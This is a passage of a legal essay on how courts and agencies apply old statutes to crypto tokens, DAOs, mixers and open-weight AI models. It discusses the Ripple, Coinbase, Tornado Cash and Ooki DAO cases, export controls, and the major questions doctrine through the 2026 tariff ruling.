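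She also dismissed the claim about BUSD, a Binance-branded stablecoin that holders could redeem for one dollar. Buyers of such a token have no reason to expect its price to rise, as Rakoff had said of stablecoins in general. She dismissed the claim about Simple Earn, a program that paid interest on tokens customers lent to Binance, but kept the claims about a similar program for BNB holders and the staking program of Binance's American affiliate.

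### The token as a commodity

The CFTC had an easier task than the SEC, because the key term in its statute refers to a kind of thing. The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 defines "commodity" with a list that runs from wheat to frozen concentrated orange juice. The definition also covers nearly all other goods and articles, along with any services, rights and interests on which people trade futures, now or later. The main exceptions are onions and movie box-office receipts. A judge applying this definition to a token doesn't have to ask who sold it or what anyone promised.

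Patrick McDonnell sold customers advice on trading Bitcoin and other tokens, took money to trade for them, and then cut off contact and kept the money. In *CFTC v. McDonnell*, in March 2018, Judge Jack Weinstein held that virtual currencies are commodities because people exchange them in a market for a uniform quality and value. He also held that the CFTC could pursue fraud in ordinary purchases that involved no futures. That August, after a trial, he ordered McDonnell to pay about $1.1 million.

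The promoters of another token, My Big Coin, argued that it could not be a commodity because nobody traded futures on it. In September 2018 Judge Rya Zobel of the federal court in Massachusetts rejected this argument. She classified virtual currencies as a category, so it was enough that My Big Coin was a virtual currency and that futures existed on another one, Bitcoin. Earlier courts had similarly treated natural gas as one commodity wherever sellers delivered it. In July 2024 Judge Mary Rowland in Chicago applied the definition of a commodity to two obscure tokens, OHM and Klima, in a case against the fund manager Sam Ikkurty, and ordered payments of more than $120 million.

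These three wins are weaker evidence than they may appear. All the cases involved fraud, so the judges had little reason to read the CFTC's powers narrowly, and McDonnell had no lawyer. The rulings also don't settle whether anything is a security, since a token can be a commodity while a particular sale of it is an investment contract.

| Case | Object | Test applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple | Contract sales to professional buyers, $728.9 million | Howey, for buyers who knew they were paying Ripple | Investment contracts |
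| Ripple | Ripple's own sales on exchanges, $757.6 million | Howey, for buyers who did not know whom they were paying | Not investment contracts |
| Ripple | Staff pay and grants, $609 million | Investment of money | Not investment contracts |
| Terraform | Tokens together with the programs and promises around them | Howey, whatever the manner of sale | Investment contracts |
| Coinbase | Exchange trades in 13 tokens | Howey, for the token's ecosystem | Plausibly investment contracts |
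| Coinbase | Staking program | Howey, for the service | Plausibly an investment contract |
| Coinbase | Wallet app | Definition of "broker" | Not a broker |
| Binance | BNB sold by Binance | Howey, sale by sale | Claims went forward |
| Binance | BNB resold by other holders | Howey, sale by sale | Claims dismissed |
| Binance | BUSD stablecoin | Expectation of profit | Claim dismissed |
| McDonnell | Virtual currency as a category | Definition of "commodity" | Commodity |

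### One purchase, five years after launch

Suppose Northgate, the invented storage company that sold tokens at 5 cents, has been running its network for five years. A woman buys 5,000 tokens on an exchange at 20 cents each, for $1,000. She does not know that the seller is an early buyer who paid $250 for them. Northgate receives none of her money. It still employs engineers, publishes plans and holds 300 million tokens, now worth $60 million.

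Under Torres's approach this is probably not an investment contract. She left open whether resales between ordinary holders qualify, but she excluded Ripple's exchange sales because buyers couldn't know whom they were paying. That reason applies more strongly here, because the buyer is in fact paying a stranger. Jackson would probably reach the same result unless the SEC could allege something more about the resale. If the anonymous seller were Northgate itself, Torres would still find no investment contract, because the buyer couldn't know she was paying Northgate. The SEC would have a better chance with Jackson, who let the claims about Binance's own later sales go forward.

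Rakoff would ask whether Northgate's public statements would lead a reasonable buyer to expect profits from its work, and on these facts they would. But his reasoning doesn't fit perfectly, because he spoke of exchange buyers making "capital contributions" that the company would put to use, and this woman has contributed nothing to Northgate. Failla's approach fits better because she ties holders together through the network's success as well as through pooled money. She would probably say yes for as long as Northgate keeps promoting and building. If Northgate dissolved and volunteers ran the network, the answer should be no even under her approach, because holders would have no promoter to rely on.

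For the CFTC the token is a commodity in every version, so the agency could sue anyone who defrauded the woman.

If her purchase counted as a securities transaction, the man who sold her the tokens would probably not have to register the sale, because the 1933 Act exempts most resales by ordinary holders. The exchange, however, would have to register as a securities exchange or remove the token. The classification of a $1,000 purchase between strangers therefore matters mainly to the platform, which is why the SEC spent so much effort on resales in its cases against Coinbase and Binance.

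Of the four approaches, Jackson's seems the soundest for a term like "investment contract". The government must show that such an arrangement exists in each kind of sale, and a company can't escape the securities laws by selling its own tokens anonymously. But a buyer who relies on a company's promises may get no disclosure merely because she bought from someone else. The ecosystem approach avoids that problem, but leaves it unclear when a token stops being sold as a security.

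### Listing the objects

The disagreement suggests handling any classification dispute by listing every object the government could mean and applying the definition to each one separately. The list should include the thing itself, each kind of transaction in it, any service built on it, the platform where people trade or use it, and the company behind it.

The next step is to identify what sort of object the definition describes. "Commodity" describes things, "investment contract" describes dealings and "broker" describes a business. An argument skips a step if it applies a word for dealings to a thing, as the SEC did when it argued that tokens "embody" contracts. It also helps to ask who would owe the duty if the definition applied, since the answer often shows which object the agency cares about.

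A ruling that a statute covers one token, sale or platform doesn't mean it covers another. The SEC won on Ripple's contract sales and lost on its exchange sales, though the token and the seller were the same. Similarly, a company may show that its product falls outside a definition and still have a service that falls inside it.

For an AI system, the main objects to classify are the model weights, remote access to the model, a single output and the company. A term written for goods or technology may fit the weights, while remote access is closer to a service. A single output, whether text, code or imagery, can raise a legal question that the model as a whole does not, for instance when it contains technical instructions that are themselves subject to export control. A term such as "supplier" naturally applies to the company, whatever its model can do.

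Suppose an engineer in another country asks an American model for help with a machine part. The engineer has used a service and one answer has crossed the border, but the model's weights have not moved. Saying that "the AI was exported" is unclear unless we specify whether "the AI" means the weights, the service or the answer.

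## Checking whether anyone owns or controls the technology

Even when it is clear which object the government wants to classify, there may be nobody to carry out the legal duty and no property to freeze. Ripple Labs and Coinbase were companies with officers and bank accounts, so their cases didn't raise this problem, but it was central to the litigation over Tornado Cash, a program for hiding where crypto came from, and Ooki DAO, a trading platform with no company behind it.

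### The Tornado Cash sanctions

Anyone can read the Ethereum blockchain, so a person who learns which address is yours can see every payment you have made from it. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that makes payments harder to trace. A user sends, say, 100 Ether to a pool and receives a password. Later she uses the password to withdraw 100 Ether to a different address. If she is the only user, the connection is obvious, but when thousands of people deposit and withdraw the same amount, an observer can't easily match withdrawals to deposits.

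The pools are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. The developers uploaded them in 2019 and could change them until 2020, when they gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, nobody has been able to change, remove or switch off the pools. The developers then announced a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes decisions by voting with tokens. Holders of its token, TORN, can vote on new projects and optional features but have no say over the pools.

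The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, found that criminals were using the pools too. It said the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team, sent 2,000 Ether from a theft of more than $600 million through Tornado Cash in batches of 100. OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, and in November it reissued the order to cover 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans could no longer use the pools without a license. Six users sued, including one who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the money to him.

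OFAC relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA lets him block "property" in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". The government therefore had to show that Tornado Cash was a foreign person or organization, that the smart contracts were property, and that Tornado Cash had an interest in them.

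### How the district court found an owner

In August 2023 Judge Robert Pitman of the federal court in Austin ruled for the government on all three points in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023). This was ten months before *Loper Bright*, and he accepted OFAC's own definitions, citing the extra deference courts gave agencies on national security. OFAC's regulations define an "entity" to include an association, which Pitman read in its ordinary sense, as people who have combined for a common purpose. He thought the founders, developers and DAO fitted this description, since they had advertised jobs and kept a fund to pay contributors. He didn't think it mattered that many TORN holders never voted, because many shareholders don't vote either.

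OFAC's definition of property included "contracts of any nature whatsoever". Pitman treated a smart contract as a unilateral contract, meaning an open offer that anyone can accept by meeting its terms. A vending machine's owner makes the same kind of offer, and the machine, like a smart contract, works without an attendant.

Pitman looked at the relayers to find that the DAO had an interest. Relayers are intermediaries who make withdrawals for users so that paying a fee doesn't reveal the users' identities. They handled about 84% of transactions, and these transactions earned TORN for the DAO. The plaintiffs compared the DAO to a power company, which profits from hot weather without owning it. Pitman answered that a power company does own the equipment it uses to deliver electricity.

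### Why the appeals court disagreed

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the district judge in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024). Judge Don Willett based the decision only on the meaning of "property" and did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the contracts.

After *Loper Bright*, Willett had to find the best reading of "property" himself. Dictionaries from around 1977 define it as something a person can own, and owning a thing means having at least some control over it, usually including the right to keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools. Even under the sanctions, the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

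Willett found that the government would also lose under OFAC's definition. Everything on OFAC's list, from bank deposits to patents, is something people can own, and the closing phrase "any other property" doesn't change what property is. He held that the pools were not contracts, though they are called smart contracts, because a contract needs two parties and a user who sends Ether to a pool has no other party to deal with. The owner of a vending machine can restock it or unplug it, but the developers could do nothing to the pools after 2020. If they had ever made an open offer, they withdrew it when they gave up control. The relayer fees didn't support the government's case either, because they came from a separate contract that people could still change.

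He also held that the pools were not "services", because a service involves human effort. He called them tools that people use in providing a service. This reasoning is less convincing than his reasoning about ownership. A payroll program can pay thousands of employees overnight with no human effort, and most people would call that a service, probably because a company keeps the program running and can be blamed when it fails. On that view, whether the pools are a service also depends on whether anyone controls them.

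The government kept other powers. OFAC had already sanctioned the Lazarus Group itself, and prosecutors had charged two of Tornado Cash's developers with money laundering, a crime that doesn't depend on whether the code is property. Willett also treated smart contracts that developers can still change as a separate case, since the developers could disconnect them to comply with sanctions.

Treasury tried to use that distinction by asking the district court to limit the judgment to the unchangeable contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a crypto advocacy group. But on March 21, 2025, Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told the court that the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. Pitman nevertheless declared the sanctions unlawful in April and barred OFAC from enforcing them. Treasury had chosen not to appeal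 the Fifth Circuit's ruling, according to the law firm Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). The Supreme Court therefore never considered the property question, and courts outside the Fifth Circuit can still answer it differently.

### Ooki DAO and the administrator keys

From 2019, the company bZeroX ran software on Ethereum that let people borrow money to bet on the prices of tokens. The Commodity Exchange Act requires most businesses that offer such bets to the public to register with the CFTC, and the CFTC's rules require them to check who their customers are. bZeroX did neither. It held administrator keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and direct customers' funds. In August 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, which kept the platform running and collected the fees. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected this to put the platform beyond regulators'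 reach.

When the CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022, it could find nobody to accept the complaint. According to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, the court let the agency post it in the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website. Nobody came to court. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who defended the DAO would have revealed their membership and might have become personally liable for its actions.

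In June 2023, Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for the CFTC in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*. He noted that the Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person" and defines the word to include associations. He had already found that the DAO was an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. He ordered it to stop breaking the law and to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. He also ordered its website removed because the public reached the platform through it.

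The ruling is weak authority because the DAO defaulted, so Orrick had to take the CFTC's allegations as true. Four outside groups filed arguments supporting the DAO, but these were mostly about how the law should characterize DAOs in general. Their one factual objection was that the token holders' votes did not amount to operating the platform, and Orrick replied that the token holders controlled the keys.

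### Swapping the two cases

Orrick interpreted "person" and Willett interpreted "property", so the rulings don't conflict. A government agency can sue a DAO as a person even if some of the DAO's software is nobody's property.

If the CFTC had sued Tornado Cash's DAO, it could have argued that there was a defendant, as Pitman had found. But an order to stop the mixing would have achieved little, because the DAO could not stop the pools. If OFAC had sanctioned a foreign version of the Ooki platform, it could have pointed to the keys, the fees and the power to suspend trading, and Willett would probably have accepted that somebody owned the platform.

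A developer who wants to avoid both kinds of case therefore has a reason to give up control completely. But Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* discusses legislation that requires DAOs to use smart contracts "capable of upgrade or amendment", and developers who comply may bring their software back within OFAC's power.

### Who answers for published weights

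The developer of an open-weight model also gives up control, though in a different way. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, users are then free to put the model to any use, including cyberattacks.

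Suppose an American company called Alder posts the weights of a powerful model on a public website on Monday. By Friday 10,000 people have downloaded the file. One is a student in Lisbon, who removes the model's safeguards and posts her own version. Another works for a company in Singapore that starts selling access to the model.

If anybody exported the file from the United States, it was Alder, because it put the file where foreigners could download it. Anyone who runs a copy is an operator, so there may be thousands, and Alder may not know any of them. Ownership is the hardest question. Alder might hold a copyright in the weights, but it is unsettled whether numbers produced by automated training qualify. Even if they do, a typical open license would let everyone copy and alter them.

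*Van Loon* only partly supports the conclusion that published weights are nobody's property. Tornado Cash's pools run on a network that no single person can switch off, whereas a model runs on particular computers that their owners can turn off. Someone therefore controls each copy, even though nobody controls all of them. A copy on a foreign company's server is probably property in which a foreigner has an interest, but the model as a whole, meaning every copy in the world, probably is not. No court has decided either point.

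### Exemptions for published information

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations govern exports from the United States, but they exclude most published technology and software. To count as published, material must be available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Model weights seem to fit the exclusion well if their license lets anyone copy them, and less well if it limits who may redistribute them. On the ordinary reading, once Alder has posted its file, neither the student nor the Singapore company needs a U.S. export license to copy it.

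The Commerce Department wrote the exclusion for published technology and software, and can narrow it. It has already done so for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine produce a gun. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended export controls to some model weights, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes, but not to published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

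IEEPA has its own exemption, which would be harder to change because Congress wrote it. Under the Berman Amendment of 1988, the President cannot use IEEPA to regulate trade in informational materials, such as books, films and phonograph records. Congress later made clear that the exemption applies regardless of format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the amendment to block the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

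Whether weights count as informational materials is an open question. The objection that people can't learn much by reading a file of weights is weak, because the exemption for informational materials covers phonograph records, which people can't read either. A better objection is that a record plays back a work that somebody made, while a model produces new text and code on request and so is closer to a machine. The Harvard Law Review reports that a plaintiff has already raised the exemption in a suit over remote access to Anthropic's models. Even if the exemption covers weights, it excludes material that the government controls for export on national-security grounds.

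The First Amendment may also protect weights directly. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

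### Acting before release, or somewhere else

One could object that all this matters only after publication. On the Sunday before the release, Alder is a known company with an address, and the weights are a file on its servers. The government could stop one upload instead of having to find 10,000 users. It has also shown that it can act quickly against a single developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreigners its two strongest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone, which it could still do because the models were closed. China may also be preparing to act before models are released. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interprets a Chinese proposal for AI export controls as a sign that the government could cut off the supply of Chinese open models, though it isn't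 doing so now.

In practice this reply is right, since few companies can train a frontier model. The legal position is less certain. Alder could argue that posting the weights is what publishes them, so it never exports anything the regulations cover. The Commerce Department could answer that the exclusion protects only material that is already public, and that the first upload releases technology to foreigners while it is still private. The Department would also need a control that covers the weights, such as a new list entry or an is-informed letter. No court has ruled on a government attempt to stop the first publication of a model's weights, and the outcome might depend on the First Amendment as much as on the regulations.

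An American rule on first publication would also do little about foreign developers. Prominent open-weight developers include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. According to an article in Lawfare, Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under a permissive license the day after the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, and advertised it as free of borders. These companies are identifiable too, and the department can put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. As of mid-October, it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over allegations of copying American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Listing Z.ai would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not delete the copies of GLM-5.2 that Americans already have.

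Export controls can also apply to computing power. Khawam thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and a chip is a good candidate because it has a maker, a buyer and a location. But Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, doubts that chips are a lasting chokepoint, citing weak enforcement, a growing grey market and developers who adapt their algorithms (*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). Since people will get around any single control, it recommends several layers, including limits based on the computing power used in training and controls on access to inference, when a finished model answers requests.

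The developer of a closed model can control access to it. For an open model, the government would have to regulate data centers and hosting companies, or make developers check who is downloading the file. According to an article in Just Security, such checks would destroy the openness of open models. In the Alder example, a hosting rule could reach the company in Singapore if it used American chips or had American customers. The rule would not reach the student in Lisbon if her version was small enough to run on her own computer.

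## Testing for a major question

An agency can have a plausible reading of the definition, a clear object and an identifiable owner, and still lose under the major questions doctrine if it claims a power of vast economic and political significance without clear authorization from Congress. The doctrine matters only when the agency has a reasonable argument from the text, because an agency that misreads the statute loses without it.

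This makes the major questions doctrine attractive to companies that can't easily deny that an old statute's words cover what they do. Crypto companies raised it in at least four courts and lost each time. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's tariffs, and three justices relied on the doctrine in doing so.

### Tobacco, cars and power plants

The law firm Hunton's *Special Analysis* traces the modern doctrine to *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had decided in 1996 that nicotine was a "drug" and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The agency had a good textual argument, since the statute defines drugs to include articles intended to affect how the body works. Five justices still ruled against it because the FDA had said for decades that it had no power over tobacco, and Congress had passed separate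 tobacco laws on that understanding. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that Congress was unlikely to have delegated a question of such economic and political significance so cryptically. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had refused to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because, relying on the tobacco case, it doubted that Congress had given it the power. The Clean Air Act defines "air pollutant" to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the outside air, and five justices held that carbon dioxide plainly qualifies. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that the legislators who wrote the Act might not have foreseen global warming, but he thought they had chosen broad language to keep it from becoming obsolete as science changed.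 He distinguished the tobacco case on the grounds that the FDA would have had to ban cigarettes if it had applied its statute faithfully, whereas the EPA could limit emissions without banning cars and had never consistently denied having the power.

The Court considered the term "air pollutant" again in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). Another part of the Clean Air Act requires permits for buildings and plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of an air pollutant a year. Those limits suit soot and sulfur, but an ordinary office building's boiler can emit that much carbon dioxide. If greenhouse gases counted, millions of small sources, including schools and churches, would need permits. The definition had not changed since 2007, but applying it here would have had far larger consequences. The Court held that "air pollutant" did not automatically include greenhouse gases under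 the permit rules. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress must speak clearly if it wants an agency to make decisions of vast economic and political significance.

The Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the EPA set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had traditionally taken this to mean equipment or practices that make a plant cleaner. In 2015 it decided that the best system included moving electricity production from coal to natural gas, wind and solar. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that such a shift could be called a "system" but held that a merely plausible reading was not enough. The provision was obscure and the EPA had seldom used it, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programs.

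### The signs of a major question

The doctrine applies to agency actions of major economic and political significance. The Court has never set a threshold, but the sums have been large. The student loan cancellation in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) would have cost about $430 billion, and the COVID-19 ban on evictions nearly $50 billion. The size of the action relative to the program matters too. Abramowicz and Duffy point out that the majority in *Nebraska* accepted that the Secretary of Education could cancel some loans, but not that Congress had approved cancelling so many.

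Old or vague wording counts against the agency, particularly if the power it claims is much larger than the verb suggests. In *Nebraska* the statute let the Secretary "waive or modify" loan rules. The majority held that "modify" did not cover a change as large as the Secretary's, which it compared, quoting an earlier Scalia opinion, to saying that the French Revolution "modified" the status of the French nobility.

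Courts are also suspicious when an agency finds a new power in a statute it has administered for decades. In 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to require COVID-19 vaccination or testing for 84 million workers, although it had never adopted that kind of public health rule in its fifty years. A long, consistent practice helps the government because it suggests that people understood the statute that way from the beginning.

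An agency has a harder time in court when it acts outside its expertise. On the same day in January 2022, the Court blocked OSHA's vaccine mandate for most large employers but allowed the health department to require vaccination for staff at hospitals and nursing homes that take federal money. The Court regarded OSHA's mandate as a general public health measure, which went beyond the agency's responsibility for workplaces. The health department was doing its ordinary work of setting safety conditions for health facilities. Hunton notes that the Court didn't formally say it was applying the doctrine in the health department case.

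The repeated failure of bills in Congress is the weakest sign of a major question. It may show that legislators regard the matter as theirs to decide and haven't agreed to the agency's policy. But a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to the policy, or because some members think existing law already covers the subject. Failed bills are also weak evidence of what a different Congress meant decades earlier.

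| Case | What the government claimed | Words it relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson (2000) | Power to regulate tobacco | "drug" and "device" | Lost |
| Massachusetts v. EPA (2007) | That it had no power over greenhouse gases from cars | "air pollutant" | Lost, so the power existed |
| Utility Air (2014) | Permits for millions of small sources | "air pollutant" | Lost on small sources |
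| Alabama Association of Realtors (2021) | Nationwide ban on evictions | Measures "necessary" to stop the spread of disease | Lost |
| NFIB v. OSHA (2022) | Vaccination or testing for 84 million workers | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Lost |
| Biden v. Missouri (2022) | Vaccination for health facility staff | General power over health and safety at funded facilities | Won |
| West Virginia v. EPA (2022) | Shift from coal to cleaner power | "best system of emission reduction" | Lost |
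| Biden v. Nebraska (2023) | $430 billion of loan cancellation | "waive or modify" | Lost |

Judges use the signs to guess whether Congress meant to delegate a power, rather than counting them. In the tobacco case, the FDA could fairly say that addictive substances were within its expertise, but it lost because it had long denied having the power to regulate tobacco. People who agree on the signs can still disagree about the answer.

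### Four defeats for crypto companies

Crypto regulation looks like a plausible candidate for the major questions doctrine. The securities statutes date from the 1930s, "investment contract" is a vague term, and Congress has considered many crypto bills. Terraform Labs, whose tokens collapsed in 2022, made these points when it asked Judge Jed Rakoff to dismiss the SEC's case.

On July 31, 2023, Rakoff rejected the argument because he saw the SEC's work as routine. He thought crypto was an important industry, but not nearly as important as energy or tobacco. In his view, the SEC was not claiming much power over the economy, because securities law mostly requires sellers to disclose information. Congress had also written the definition of a security as a long list meant to cover instruments not yet invented.

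Other companies kept making the argument, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Companies Push High Court Doctrine Despite Terra Setback* (2023) reported a week later. Coinbase raised it, and the Blockchain Association's *Coinbase Amicus Brief* (2023) accused the SEC of trying to rewrite "investment contract". In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected it. She found the crypto market smaller than the securities industries that Congress had expressly put under the SEC. She also stressed that the SEC was developing the law "by accretion", one case at a time. Coinbase wanted her to wait for Congress, but she said agencies and judges have to work with existing law until it changes.

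Judge Amy Berman Jackson, in the Binance case, and Judge William Orrick, in the case against Payward, which runs the Kraken exchange, reached the same result later in 2024. Both held that the SEC was not claiming a "transformative" expansion of its authority, a term the Supreme Court had used in *Utility Air* and *West Virginia*. Some precedent from long before crypto supported the SEC, since courts had treated sales of Scotch whisky and breeding beavers as investment contracts when a promoter promised to do the work that would make them profitable.

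No court appears to have accepted the argument in a crypto case. But all four rulings came from district judges, and such rulings don't bind other courts, as Mayer Brown's *Ripple Is Not a Tidal Wave* (2023) notes of the Ripple and Terraform decisions. The rulings also came early in their cases, but this matters less than it did for the facts about what each company promised, because whether a question is major is mostly a matter of law. In January 2025 Failla allowed Coinbase to take its dispute to the appeals court in New York before any trial. Senator Lummis (2025), a Wyoming Republican, supported the company with a brief that invoked the doctrine. The SEC dropped the case the next month, so the appeals court never ruled on the argument.

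### How large is the question?

Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly one describes the agency's claim. Northgate, the invented storage company, sold $20 million of tokens to 5,000 buyers. Whether the SEC can regulate that sale is a small question, and the agency has been answering questions like it since 1946. But the same lawsuit can also raise the question of whether the SEC can regulate crypto, a market worth trillions of dollars. The four judges mostly chose the narrower question.

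This choice is reasonable when the defendant is Northgate, but less so when it is Coinbase. The SEC said it was only enforcing the law against one company, but a final victory over Coinbase, the largest American exchange, would have forced every competitor to register or remove similar tokens. An agency shouldn't be able to avoid the doctrine by dividing a large claim of authority into separate lawsuits.

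However, the SEC can argue that the doctrine does not apply when it sues to enforce a statute. When the EPA issues a rule, it uses power that Congress delegated, and courts apply the doctrine to decide whether Congress really delegated that much. When the SEC sues over an unregistered sale, it is enforcing a duty to register that Congress itself imposed, and the judge, not the SEC, decides whether the sale falls under it. On this view, the ordinary tools for reading statutes should be enough. The Supreme Court has not said whether the doctrine applies to an enforcement suit of this kind.

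### The case for being slow with new technology

Abramowicz and Duffy think the four judges should have examined the major questions issue more closely. They think the doctrine's reasoning supports their general advice against applying old statutes to major new technology, because a legislature that could not have considered a technology has not decided what to do about it. They don't claim that the doctrine itself settles the crypto cases.

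They begin with Rakoff's comparison. In 2024 the total market value of crypto exceeded $2 trillion, while the ten largest tobacco companies were together worth $453 billion. They accept that crypto has affected American life less than tobacco or energy has, but think a court should also ask how much the regulation would change the technology. Crypto's selling point is that people can trade without banks and other intermediaries. Registration is expensive and assumes somebody is in charge, so it would probably favor a few large companies and discourage the decentralized projects that make the technology new.

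They also reject Failla's comparison, because the market value of all securities includes the factories, buildings and everything else that companies own, whereas the value of crypto is only the value of the tokens. And they doubt that the SEC was building law case by case, because each new case should be a short step from the last one, and they don't think any series of short steps leads from an orange grove to a decentralized network.

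Their best evidence comes from two 1866 decisions about photography. The Copyright Act of 1831 protected "any print or engraving", and Congress wrote it before anyone could make paper prints from a photographic negative. In *Wood v. Abbott*, a seller of photographs claimed protection because people in the trade called them prints. The court refused because printing in 1831 meant pressing an image onto a surface, and a photograph is made by light. By then, Congress had passed a law that covered photographs. In *Rossiter v. Hall*, decided a few months later, a defendant who had photographed a copyrighted engraving argued that this was not copying. He lost because the Act forbade anyone to "copy" the work, and that word was meant to include methods nobody had listed.

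Abramowicz and Duffy think both courts were right. "Print" referred to a particular technique, while "copy" referred to a result that any technique could produce. The ruling on copying also did not harm photography as a whole, since it only stopped photographers from reproducing other people's work. They would give similar room to AI companies. For example, they would not hold a company liable for libel over its chatbot's false statements while the technology is young, though the doctrine itself doesn't apply to such a suit, which involves no agency.

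### Replies to Abramowicz and Duffy

The comparison with tobacco is weaker than the figures suggest. Roughly half of the $2 trillion was Bitcoin, which the SEC agreed was not a security. The figure is also worldwide, while the SEC's main concern is with American buyers and sellers. And a tobacco company's value reflects the profits that investors expect from it, while a token's value is often just the price at which the last one sold. Abramowicz and Duffy make the same complaint about Failla's comparison, and it applies to their own. They could drop the comparison without losing much, because their better point is about how registration would change the technology.

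A more serious difficulty is that the approach favors companies that act before regulators do. When the SEC published its report on The DAO in July 2017, all crypto tokens were worth less than $100 billion. By late 2024 they were worth more than $2 trillion. Neither the statute nor the SEC's reading of it had changed, but the reading had become far more "major." A company that ignores the law and grows quickly can therefore cite its growth as a reason the law shouldn't apply to it. A competitor that registers, or stays out of the business because it can't, gains no such advantage.

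Abramowicz and Duffy answer part of this by saying that fraud remains illegal and that no regulation may be better than incoherent regulation. They also think a court's ruling can be hard to undo, whereas a lack of regulation may seem more provisional if judges explain that they are leaving the matter to Congress. Congress has usually caught up, they note, with statutes on radio in 1912, broadcasting and telephones in 1934 and telecommunications in 1996. How reassuring that is depends on how much happens before Congress acts. Terraform collapsed in the meantime, and the Clarity Act had still not passed by September 2026, although Congress had legislated on stablecoins in the GENIUS Act of 2025.

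The photography cases suggest considering whether a statutory term names a technique or an effect, which is narrower than a general presumption against applying old law. "Air pollutant", defined to include any substance that enters the air, names an effect, and so does "copy". The Howey test also describes an effect, in which people put in money and expect profits from someone else's work. When Kik sold tokens to fund its business, buyers needed the information that registration exists to provide, whatever software the tokens ran on. Caution about applying old law makes more sense for a network that no company runs, where nobody is in a position to make the disclosures that registration would require.

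### The tariff case

The Supreme Court considered applying the doctrine to a president's actions in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. He then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind the Tornado Cash sanctions, to put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued.

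IEEPA lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of property in which foreigners have an interest. On February 20, 2026, six justices held that this power does not include imposing tariffs. Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that the government could not name a statute in which "regulate" included taxing. The SEC, for example, can regulate trading in securities but can't tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make part of the statute unconstitutional. And when Congress does delegate tariff powers, it uses words like "duty" and usually sets limits on the rate or duration.

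The six agreed on all of that, but not on the major questions doctrine. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on it. Roberts thought the stakes were larger than in any earlier case, since the government had cited forecasts that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years. He also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, because he thought having emergency powers tends to lead presidents to declare emergencies.

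Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine was unnecessary. According to Hunton, she paired the verbs in IEEPA with their objects, counted nearly 100 actions the President may take, and found that none raises revenue. Gorsuch questioned her consistency because she had read equally broad words generously when the government was defending vaccine mandates and loan cancellation.

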